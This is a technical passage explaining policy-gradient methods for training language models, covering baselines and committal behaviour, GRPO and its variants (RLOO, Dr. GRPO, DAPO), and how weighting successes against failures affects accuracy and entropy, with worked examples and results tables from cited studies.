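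Many language-model projects have dropped critics because they take a lot of compute and are hard to train. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would succeed from a partial solution. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between random seeds. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 did improve with size, and led to better results in mathematics training. They also needed information about the model whose solutions they scored, because the chance of success depends on which model is solving the problem. Without that information, even GPT-5 predicted poorly.

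Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information that the policy didn't have, such as the full solution to a sudoku. The proof still holds because the solution doesn't depend on what the model writes. The critic with this extra information did better than an ordinary critic in all four of their experiments. The improvement was largest in sudoku, where a half-filled grid is hard to judge without the solution.

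### Same variance, different results

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) tested whether two baselines with the same variance work equally well, as they would if only noise mattered. It compared baselines at equal distances above and below b*, which have equal variance because the variance is quadratic in b.

Their main experiments use the **natural policy gradient**, a variant of REINFORCE that accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. With softmax, it changes only the chosen action's score, by α(r − b)/π(a). Ordinary REINFORCE changes that score by α(r − b)(1 − π(a)), which shrinks towards zero as the action becomes nearly certain, while the natural gradient's change does not.

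The task was a bandit, in which each attempt is a single choice, with three actions that always paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy was unfavourable, with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Chung and colleagues ran the training fifteen times with each baseline:

| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | Some runs settled on the action that pays 0.7 |
| b* | Some runs settled on the action that pays 0.7 |
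| b* + 0.5 | All runs reached the best action |
| Mean return | All runs headed for the best action, but slowly |

With a low baseline, most advantages are positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries. Chung and colleagues call this **committal** behaviour. With a high baseline, most advantages are negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat the actions it tries and more likely to try others. This non-committal behaviour can slow learning, but the agent is less likely to get stuck. The first and last rows of the two-action table show the same contrast.

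Even the minimum-variance baseline can fail, because it can lie below the second-best reward. If the three actions start with equal probabilities, b* is about 0.57. Each draw of the 0.7 action then makes that action more likely, and b* stays below 0.7 as long as the agent keeps drawing it. Chung and colleagues proved that the agent has a positive probability of drawing it forever. They also proved that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best action, despite its higher variance, because every draw makes the best action more likely. But a designer rarely knows the two highest rewards in advance.

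In a simpler experiment, two actions gave rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. This is equivalent to giving rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline, so the result applies directly to agents that receive only positive rewards. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the agent ended on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this.

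### How fast is too fast

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, use a measure of commitment called the **committal rate**. If an agent happens to draw the same action at every step, the total probability of the other actions shrinks. The committal rate is the largest κ for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of steps.

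The dividing line is κ = 1. If the other actions' total probability at step t is 1/t², counting from t = 2, the chance that the agent has tried none of them by step n is ½ · (1 + 1/n), which never falls below 50%. If their total probability is 1/t, that chance is 1/n, which goes to zero, so the agent eventually tries something else.

When rewards are positive, the natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate, because each time an action is sampled its score rises by at least a fixed amount, and the probabilities of the other actions shrink exponentially. Subtracting the mean return lowers the rate to 1. As one action's probability approaches 1, the mean return approaches that action's reward, so its advantage shrinks towards zero. Variance can't explain the difference in rates, since it grows without limit near a deterministic policy with or without the baseline.

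Mei and colleagues proved that the natural gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The proof requires the true mean return, not an estimate. If rewards are noisy, it also requires a learning rate that depends on the true average reward of the chosen action. Convergence can still be slow. In a simulation with twenty actions and very noisy rewards, the agent started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action and took about 8 million steps to move away from it.

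Ordinary REINFORCE doesn't get stuck permanently in such tasks, even without a baseline. In *Small steps no more*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) proved that in a bandit it converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. The factor 1 − π(a) makes the steps smaller as an action becomes dominant, so the agent keeps trying the others.

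But this can take a long time. In some of Chung and colleagues' runs with ordinary REINFORCE and a low baseline, the agent was still choosing the wrong action when training ended. Smaller learning rates make the method more stable but slower. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a limit on the total reward lost during training, but the guarantee requires very small learning rates. If the gap between the best and second-best actions is halved, the learning rate must be cut to about a quarter.

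### Recognising premature commitment

When an agent commits too early, its entropy typically drops fast and its return levels off below that of other runs. Chung and colleagues saw this in a grid of four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were close to the start and a goal worth 1 was in the farthest room. With low baselines and the natural gradient, entropy fell faster and returns ended lower. With the lowest baseline, the agent reached no goal within the time limit. High baselines brought higher returns, but the policy stayed too random to be optimal.

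A policy can have low entropy because it has found the best solution or because it committed too early to a worse one. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps to tell which has happened. If the runs settle on solutions with different returns, at least some of them committed too early.

The designer should then check the signs of the advantages. If nearly all are positive, the baseline is too low. A common cause is a running average that starts at zero. In the example with rewards of 10 and 9, an average that moves 10% of the way towards each new reward takes about 28 attempts to pass 9. Until then, every action the agent tries becomes more likely. Starting the average at the mean reward from a first batch of attempts avoids this.

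Raising the baseline above the mean return is a stronger measure, but the baseline can be set too high. In a smaller grid, Chung and colleagues found that very high baselines increased the variance and lowered performance. In the four rooms, with the ordinary gradient and exactly computed action values, higher baselines raised entropy but could lower returns. But with plain REINFORCE, which relies on the returns of sampled attempts, agents with low baselines again tended to get stuck.

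The choice also matters for language models. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the group's mean reward with a baseline of 0 on problems with a solve rate of up to 0.6 and a baseline of 1 on easier ones. In the running example, with two successes in eight attempts, the successes become more likely and the six failures have no effect. On easy problems, only the failures have an effect. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this stopped a surge in entropy and raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.7% to 48.2%, while pass@16 hardly changed. Most other gains were smaller, and a few scores fell slightly. Wu and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold to 0.4 when entropy is already low, so that more problems get the high baseline.

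Other remedies don't change the baseline. Smaller steps give the agent more time to try alternatives. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy varied, stops the policy from settling fully on any action, including the best one. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), results with language models depend heavily on the size of this bonus, and sampling more randomly only postpones the loss of entropy. For bandits, Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient works with any bounded baseline if a separate policy chooses the actions and tries each one often enough, and if the updates correct for the difference between the two policies.

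No baseline can always keep the best answer from losing probability, because this can happen even when the agent follows the exact average gradient. Suppose the best answer to a problem earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 10%, a decent answer earns 0.9 and has 60%, and a bad one earns 0 and has 30%. A step of size 1 along the exact gradient changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage over the mean return of 0.64. The best answer's score rises by 0.036 and the decent one's by 0.156. The mean return rises to 0.70, but the best answer's probability falls to 9.8%.

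In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that this decline can continue until the best answer is exponentially rare, even if the original model gave it at least one time in six. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't reliably prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. Huang and colleagues instead recommend a strong penalty towards a recent copy of the policy, which the designer replaces at regular intervals. The policy can then change only slightly between replacements, but these changes can add up to the best policy.

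## Computing advantages from a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of attempts at the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline, so it needs neither a critic nor a record of earlier results. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and made it prominent a year later with the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). One of them, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

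### From rewards to advantages

For each problem the model makes G attempts and gets rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token in the attempt gets this same advantage.

In the running example, two of eight attempts succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and σ is 0.866. Each success gets 1.5/0.866 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.5/0.866 = −0.58, the same advantages as before.

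Rewards of 10 and 9 would also give these values, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every reward, and dividing by σ removes any scaling. So when there are only two possible rewards, failures get the same negative advantages whether or not the designer adds a penalty for them.

The update then follows REINFORCE, with two limits on how far the policy moves. First, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that made the attempt. It stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit, commonly 1.2, and has a similar limit for lowering it. Second, a KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek kept this penalty very weak for R1-Zero (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.

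### RLOO and Dr. GRPO

A baseline must not depend on the attempt it applies to, and the group mean breaks this rule, because it includes the attempt's own reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the average of the others instead:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

*Back to Basics* (2024) applied this method to language models and credits it to Kool and colleagues (2019). In the running example, a success has one other success among the remaining seven attempts, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. A failure has two successes among the remaining seven, so its advantage is −2/7 = −0.29. Both values are 8/7 times those from subtracting the group mean, +0.75 and −0.25. In general the factor is G/(G − 1), so including the attempt's own reward in the mean only makes every step a little smaller, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Dividing by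 σ has a bigger effect, because σ differs from problem to problem.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both the division by the standard deviation and the original GRPO formula's division of each attempt's update by the attempt's length. Dividing by length gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the model can reduce its penalties by making wrong answers longer. The paper's version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and uses A_i = r_i − mean.

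Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the growth in length, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, seems to come from how GRPO's formula treats long wrong answers.

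### Why successes and failures carry equal weight

Let p be the share of successes in the group, and leave out the division by σ for now. The Gp successes each have an advantage of 1 − p, and the G(1 − p) failures each have −p. The totals are:

successes: Gp × (1 − p)

failures: G(1 − p) × (−p)

The total advantage of the successes and that of the failures both have the size Gp(1 − p), with opposite signs. In the running example, two successes at +0.75 make +1.5 and six failures at −0.25 make −1.5. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, the failures would have three times the total weight of the successes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than two dozen ways of computing advantages by these totals. GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO all balance them, while many other methods are designed not to.

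Dividing by σ, which equals √(p(1 − p)), changes the size of both totals to G√(p(1 − p)):

| Successes out of 8 | Dr. GRPO: success / failure | Total on each side | GRPO: success / failure | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0.88 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 1.50 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 2.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 4.00 |
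| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | 0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 2.65 |

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the update without σ from comparisons between pairs of attempts. Each pair contributes the difference between its two rewards, so pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. Eight attempts make 28 pairs. The number of pairs with one success and one failure is 0 when no attempts succeed, 7 when one does, 12 when two do, and 16 when four do. The totals in the Dr. GRPO column are these counts divided by eight.

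Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, express both updates in terms of the average direction ∇ log π over the successes minus the average direction over the failures. For a given problem, GRPO's update is this difference multiplied by σ, and Dr. GRPO's is the difference multiplied by σ².

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most weight to problems that the model solves half the time, but GRPO's weight falls off more slowly. When the number of successes drops from four to one, the weight falls by about a third under GRPO and by more than half under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues regard GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard problems as a bias. But Lambert points out that removing it makes problems with only a few correct answers count for less, and those problems may be valuable to learn from.

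In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, the hardest quarter reached an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This is weak evidence about language models, because each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning one could not affect another. Also, GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, which is never more than 0.5. This at least doubles every update, so some of the difference may come from larger steps.

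### Groups without contrast

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect, whether the designer scored the failures 0, −1 or −100. A group in which every attempt succeeds has no effect either. Plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for each failure would lower the probability of all eight failed attempts, which harms training.

The probability that a group's G attempts all succeed or all fail, leaving no contrast, is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is now the policy's true solve rate. With eight attempts, this is 10% for a solve rate of 0.25 and 66% for 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with known solve rates for one 8-billion-parameter model. On average, the share of groups with no contrast would be 59% for groups of four, 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. For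 about 11% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed, and a larger group would help little or not at all on those problems.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of all-success groups grew as their model improved, so fewer problems contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. Their remedy, **dynamic sampling**, discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and keeps trying new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. When they added it as the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. Because the other changes were already in place, the filter might have had a larger or smaller effect on its own.

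Filtering out groups with no contrast discards many attempts. If 44% of groups have no contrast, filling a batch of 512 problems takes about 914 problems. At eight attempts each, the designer generates about 7,300 attempts and throws away 3,200. The designer discards a much larger share on hard problems. At a solve rate of 0.01, getting one mixed group takes about 13 groups, or 100 attempts. Yu and colleagues report that their total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates and because a few very long answers already take up most of the time in each round. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, filtering gave the fastest learning per update but needed 3.5 times as many attempts.

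Dynamic sampling has not helped in every experiment. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked after about 75 steps, and from then on training went better without dynamic sampling. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave only bad ones to compare. That doesn't fit the rule in *DAPO*, which removes a group only if all its attempts had the same outcome, so the cause is unclear.

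*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more convincingly that, with the same number of attempts for every problem, the filter mostly removes the hardest and easiest ones, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. It gives harder problems more attempts instead. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight attempts and a solve rate of 0.5, GRPO's average update is 93% as large as it would be with a very large group. With a solve rate of 0.05 it is only 54% as large, and reaching 95% takes 69 attempts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but enlarges the advantages of rare successes on hard problems. Neither approach helps with problems on which every attempt still fails, so those need other methods.

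### From one score to credit for particular tokens

GRPO works well even though it penalises the good lines of a failed solution along with the mistake. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers measured the probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO update. The probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their attempt's advantage, and the shares of tokens that rose and fell were almost the same in successes as in failures. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers updated on successes alone.

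Tokens affect one another because they share the network's parameters. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of token j is proportional to

A_j ‖g_j‖² + Σ A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩

Here g is the gradient ∇ log π for a token, A is the advantage of the attempt containing that token, and the sum runs over all other tokens k in the batch. The inner product ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ measures how much an update to one token's probability also changes the other's. Cheng and colleagues approximate this product using only the network's last layer and show that it is large mainly when the two tokens are identical and the model was unsure about both. For identical tokens, the product contains the factor (1 − π_j)(1 − π_k). If the model writes "therefore" in two places with a probability of 0.3 each time, the factor is 0.49, but if the probability is 0.99 each time, the factor is 0.0001.

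To test this, they left selected tokens out of an update and checked whether including them would have made another token's probability higher. Including randomly chosen tokens would have done so about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. For identical, low-confidence tokens, the figure was about 75%.

The **cancellation hypothesis** follows from adding up these effects. Suppose that a certain step, such as a substitution, occurs in some of the eight attempts, and that each occurrence pushes equally hard. With advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, the total push on the step is:

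| Where the step occurs | All eight attempts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|
| In every attempt | 0 | +1.5 |
| In both successes and two failures | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| In both successes and no failure | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| In one success and three failures | 0 | +0.75 |
| In four failures only | −1.0 | 0 |

Failed attempts act as a control group, so a single score for each whole attempt can give rough credit to its parts. Steps that are more common in successes become more likely, while stock phrases that open every solution get no net reinforcement. An update on successes alone would strengthen those phrases just as much as the decisive step.

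Cheng and colleagues made two separate updates from the same model checkpoint and the same batch of attempts. The joint update used all the advantages, and the successes-only update set those of the failures to zero. The researchers measured how each update changed the probability of every token in the batch. The successes-only update mostly raised symbols, articles and other formatting tokens, while the joint update shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and words that connect the steps of an argument. Part of speech is a crude test of whether a token matters, so they also had the model finish solutions 256 times from just before a token and 256 times from just after it. Tokens that the joint update had raised improved the chance of success more than those it had lowered, in both successful and failed attempts.

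If the hypothesis is right, training should suffer when successes and failures on the same problem end up in different updates. Common software does this routinely, because it splits each batch at random into smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues tried keeping all attempts at a problem together, and also balancing the numbers of successes and failures in each update. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

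| Model | Ordinary batches | Attempts kept together | Balanced outcomes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Keeping attempts together is the cleaner test because balancing also discards some attempts, which changes what the model learns from. It improved all three models, but the two whose ordinary training was stable each gained less than two points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more because its ordinary run collapsed.

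Cancellation requires a group with both successful and failed attempts. As the number of attempts per problem rose from one to eight, the difference in value between tokens whose probabilities were raised and those whose probabilities were lowered grew. When almost all attempts failed or almost all succeeded, the difference shrank and sometimes reversed. When successes are sparse, GRPO may therefore assign credit less accurately as well as less often.

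### Where the group mean misleads

A failed attempt can have a positive advantage if rewards are graded, but not if there are only two possible rewards. Suppose a second language model grades solutions from 0 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark. Seven of eight attempts score 1 and the other scores 3, so all eight fail. The mean is 1.25, so the attempt that scored 3 gets an advantage of +1.75 before any division, and the update makes a wrong solution more likely.

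Whether that is a mistake depends on the grader. If a 3 really means that the solution is closer to being right, the advantage is useful partial credit. If it only means that the wrong answer sounds better, the model learns to sound better. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below the pass mark:

baseline = max(pass mark, group mean)

In the example, the baseline becomes 5, so the advantages are −2 for the best attempt and −4 for the rest. The method is unchanged when the group's average is above the pass mark. Below it, successes and failures no longer carry equal weight, and if every attempt fails, training makes all of them less likely.

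Garg and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to rate pairs of solutions. After training on code, the version with the raised baseline did better on mathematics than the version trained with GRPO, and after training on mathematics it did better on code. They attribute this to the larger role of negative advantages, which kept the model from settling on a narrow set of answers. This result is some evidence that negative signals can help a model generalise, though it comes from a single model and an unusual task.

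Dividing by σ causes another problem with graded rewards. If seven attempts score 7.0 and one scores 7.1, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as for seven failures and one success. A difference that may be only noise in the grader counts as much as a right answer. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, would give the best attempt only +0.09. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the ranking of the attempts. The best gets +2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. This suits graders that rank attempts more reliably than they score them, but the best attempt gets +2 even when all eight are bad.

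Small groups add noise to the advantages. With two attempts and a solve rate of 0.25, both attempts succeed or both fail in 62.5% of groups, which leaves no contrast between them. In the other groups, GRPO always gives the success an advantage of +1 and the failure −1, whether the problem's solve rate is 0.1 or 0.9. An exact baseline would give the success an advantage of 0.9 on the harder problem and 0.1 on the easier one, before scaling.

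With graded rewards, noise in the group mean can even change the sign of an advantage. If the model averages 6 on a problem but four attempts happen to average 4, an attempt that scores 5 gets an advantage of +1 although it is worse than usual. Garg and colleagues estimate that the group mean is too low in about half of all groups, which makes the advantages too high. The mean is too high about as often, but they argue that overestimated advantages do more harm because they make the model commit too early. Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments with low baselines are consistent with this.

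## Weighting failures against successes

GRPO and Dr. GRPO give successes and failures the same total weight, but a designer can scale either side or leave it out. Studies of this choice seem to contradict one another. In some, a language model learns well from its failures alone, while in others, training only on failures makes it produce gibberish.

### Learning from one side only

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two separate runs, one using only its successes, much as rejection sampling does, and the other using only its failures. Each round covered 1,024 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Successes kept their usual reward of +1 and failures their usual −1. Neither run used a baseline, because all the rewards within a run were equal and subtracting their mean would have made every one zero.

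These are the shares of MATH test problems solved, in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |

The failures-only run never directly reinforced right answers. Pass@1 still rose by 12.5 points, to within a point of GRPO, and with 256 attempts per problem the model solved as many problems as before training. The successes-only model improved nearly as much on the first attempt, but with as few as four attempts per problem it did worse than the untrained model, probably because its answers had become less varied. Entropy on the test problems fell quickly in the successes-only run and stayed close to its starting level in the failures-only run.

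The results on the 2025 AIME agree but are weaker evidence. The failures-only model reached a pass@256 of 53.3% and GRPO reached 50.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The failures-only and successes-only runs may also have learned from different numbers of attempts. The untrained model solved 63% of the test problems on the first try. If it did about as well on the training problems, the successes-only run had more attempts to learn from, which could explain part of its drop in entropy.

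The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer either directly or after "thinking" at length. With thinking switched on, its pass@1 on MATH is 94.5%. Zhu and colleagues tested whether training could recover this ability with thinking switched off. Pass@1 reached 94.0% with failures-only training and 93.9% with GRPO, while successes-only training brought no improvement and lowered some scores. Their explanation is that rewarding successes strengthened the style of answer the model already preferred and suppressed a better one.

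### What an update does to one token

Suppose a model has to continue "12 − 5 =", and its probabilities are 60% for "6", 30% for "7" and 10% for "2". Zhu and colleagues analyse such a case by differentiating the probability π of the chosen token, whereas REINFORCE differentiates its logarithm. After a failure, the scores that go into the softmax change in proportion to:

chosen token y: −π(y) × (1 − π(y))

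any other token v: +π(v) × π(y)

After a success the signs are reversed. Dividing by π(y) gives the softmax rule for REINFORCE from the first section. The table lists both versions, always in the order "6", "7", "2", and the last column applies one REINFORCE update with a step size of 1:

| Model writes | Changes, from the probability | Changes, from its logarithm | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
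| "6", a failure | −0.24, +0.18, +0.06 | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 | 44%, 44%, 12% |
| "7", a success | −0.18, +0.21, −0.03 | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 | 32%, 59%, 9% |
| "2", a failure | +0.06, +0.03, −0.09 | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 71%, 26%, 3% |

The failure on "6" raises the score of "7" three times as much as that of "2", because "7" was three times as likely. This makes the right answer, "7", as likely as "6", although the model has never been rewarded for it. An entropy bonus would also lower "6", but it would raise "2" more than "7" (by 0.14 and 0.09), since it raises unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense. The factor 1 − π(y) also reduces the penalty on tokens the model is sure of. If a failed solution contains a word that had a probability of 99%, the penalty on that word is tiny, so the model keeps its ordinary grammar. Once the model stops failing on a problem, the updates on that problem stop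 too.

In the last row, penalising the rare mistake "2" makes the common mistake "6" more likely and the right answer less likely. This effect looks small if we differentiate the probability, because the factor π(y) shrinks every update on a rare token. But the models were trained on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. The gradient of that ratio starts out equal to the gradient of the logarithm, so the third column is closer to what happened in training. Penalising failures helps to the extent that the model already ranks right answers highly, which is why Zhu and colleagues describe it as refining what a model knows.

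### Scaling successes down

Zhu and colleagues also tested a compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives successes a reward of +0.1 and failures −1. In the running example, two successes have a total weight of 0.2 and six failures a total of 6, thirty times as much. The totals are equal only at a solve rate of about 91%. On MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE had a pass@1 of 76.6% and a pass@256 of 96.7%, roughly matching the best result on each measure. Unlike failures-only training, it did not get noticeably worse after hundreds of updates.

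Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, repeated the comparison in their own runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH, the variant again reached 76.3% at the first attempt (pass@1) and 96.6% within 256 attempts (pass@256), against 76.2% and 94.7% for GRPO. On Olympiad, a harder set, it was slightly behind GRPO on pass@1 (36.9% against 37.5%) and ahead on pass@256 (75.1% against 72.0%). The variant's consistent benefit is greater variety, with little or no loss of accuracy.

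Their own method keeps failures dominant but makes the reward for a success depend on how rare it is. With rewards of +1 and −1, the advantage is

A = (r − mean) / √(σ² + c²), minus 1 if the attempt failed

where c is a constant that limits how large the first part can get. With c = 1, for illustration, the running example gives successes +1.13 and failures −1.38. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success gets only +0.21 and the one failure gets −2.46. The model thus gets little encouragement to repeat what it can already do. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME to 30.1%, from 27.9% for Weighted-REINFORCE. With Llama-3.1-8B, pass@256 stayed below that of the untrained model, though closer to it than under the other methods.

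### Models that needed both

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried one-sided training on three models and compared it with DAPO, which uses both sides. Each run lasted 300 rounds. One-sided training did worse than DAPO on all three models, in different ways:

| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|
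| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained heavily on mathematics | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Guessed answers without working them out | No steady progress, then garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning | Got worse | Got worse |

The guessing is a natural result of rewarding only successes, because a bare answer that happens to be right earns the same +1 as a full solution, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. Tang and colleagues trace the garbled text to training only on penalties for failures. Each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens without directing it towards better ones, and over hundreds of rounds some of it ends up on tokens that make no sense.

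Unequal weights also disturb the cancellation that Cheng and colleagues described. In the running example, pushes of +1.5 and −1.5 cancel for a step that occurs in all eight attempts. If the designer doubles the weight of failures, the push becomes 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5, and a good step becomes less likely because failed solutions contain it too. *ResRL* (2026) identifies this as a side effect of giving failures more weight. To counter it, the method compares the model's internal representations of failed and successful attempts and penalises only the part of a failure that has no counterpart among the successes.

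The runs on the distilled model provide evidence on whether agents that learn only from successes generalise differently. Failures-only training gave lower rewards on the training problems than successes-only training, but higher scores on the validation problems. It also produced longer answers and more word sequences that had never appeared before, while successes-only training produced shorter answers and more sequences from earlier successes. Both runs damaged this model, so the comparison shows which one did less harm.

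Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both successes and failures, and varied their relative weight by multiplying the advantages of one or the other by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling the weight on successes had much the same effect as halving the weight on failures. Weighting successes more made the training reward rise faster and entropy fall, and weighting failures more had the opposite effect. A success-to-failure weight ratio of 0.5 gave the best validation results.

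This ratio of 0.5 is on a different scale from the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues used. Group-based advantages start out balanced between successes and failures, so a ratio of 0.5 gives failures twice the total weight of successes at any solve rate. The 0.1 applies to raw rewards, and at a solve rate of 0.25 it gives failures thirty times the total weight of successes. Even so, Weighted-REINFORCE averaged 0.8 to 1.2 points above DAPO on all three models in the tests by Tang and colleagues. Their results are therefore evidence for giving successes less weight and against leaving them out.

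### Which tokens to weight

In the three-action table near the start, penalising the most likely action raised entropy and penalising the least likely one lowered it. Tang and colleagues found the same in language models, where extra weight on the high-probability tokens of failed attempts raised entropy and extra weight on the low-probability tokens lowered it. The pattern was reversed for successful attempts, because rewarding an unlikely token spreads the distribution out.

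Their method, A3PO, uses both effects. At the start of training, it doubles the advantages of the least likely 20% of tokens in successes and the most likely 20% in failures, then steadily lowers this factor to 1 over 200 rounds. Average scores on five benchmarks were 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than with DAPO.

The extra weight on failures has to fade because it can make training collapse. Most projects generate attempts with one program and compute the updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widens this gap, that weighting failures more heavily widens it further, and that a large gap can cause the collapse.

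### Gradient mass and entropy

Decugis and colleagues studied the balance over much longer runs, on programming problems. They write the update for a problem as

update = m_S × (average direction of successes) − m_F × (average direction of failures)

The directions are averages of ∇ log π, as in Bay and Yearick's formula. The factors m_S and m_F are the positive and negative **gradient mass**, which is the total advantage on each side divided by the number of attempts. At a solve rate of 0.25, Dr. GRPO has a mass of 0.19 on both sides, while Weighted-REINFORCE has 0.025 for successes and 0.75 for failures.

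To vary only the balance between failures and successes, they divided the advantages of failures by a number δ, so failures count double when δ = 0.5 and half when δ = 2. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that had already learned from written-out reasoning and Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, and trained both on 25,000 competitive programming problems.

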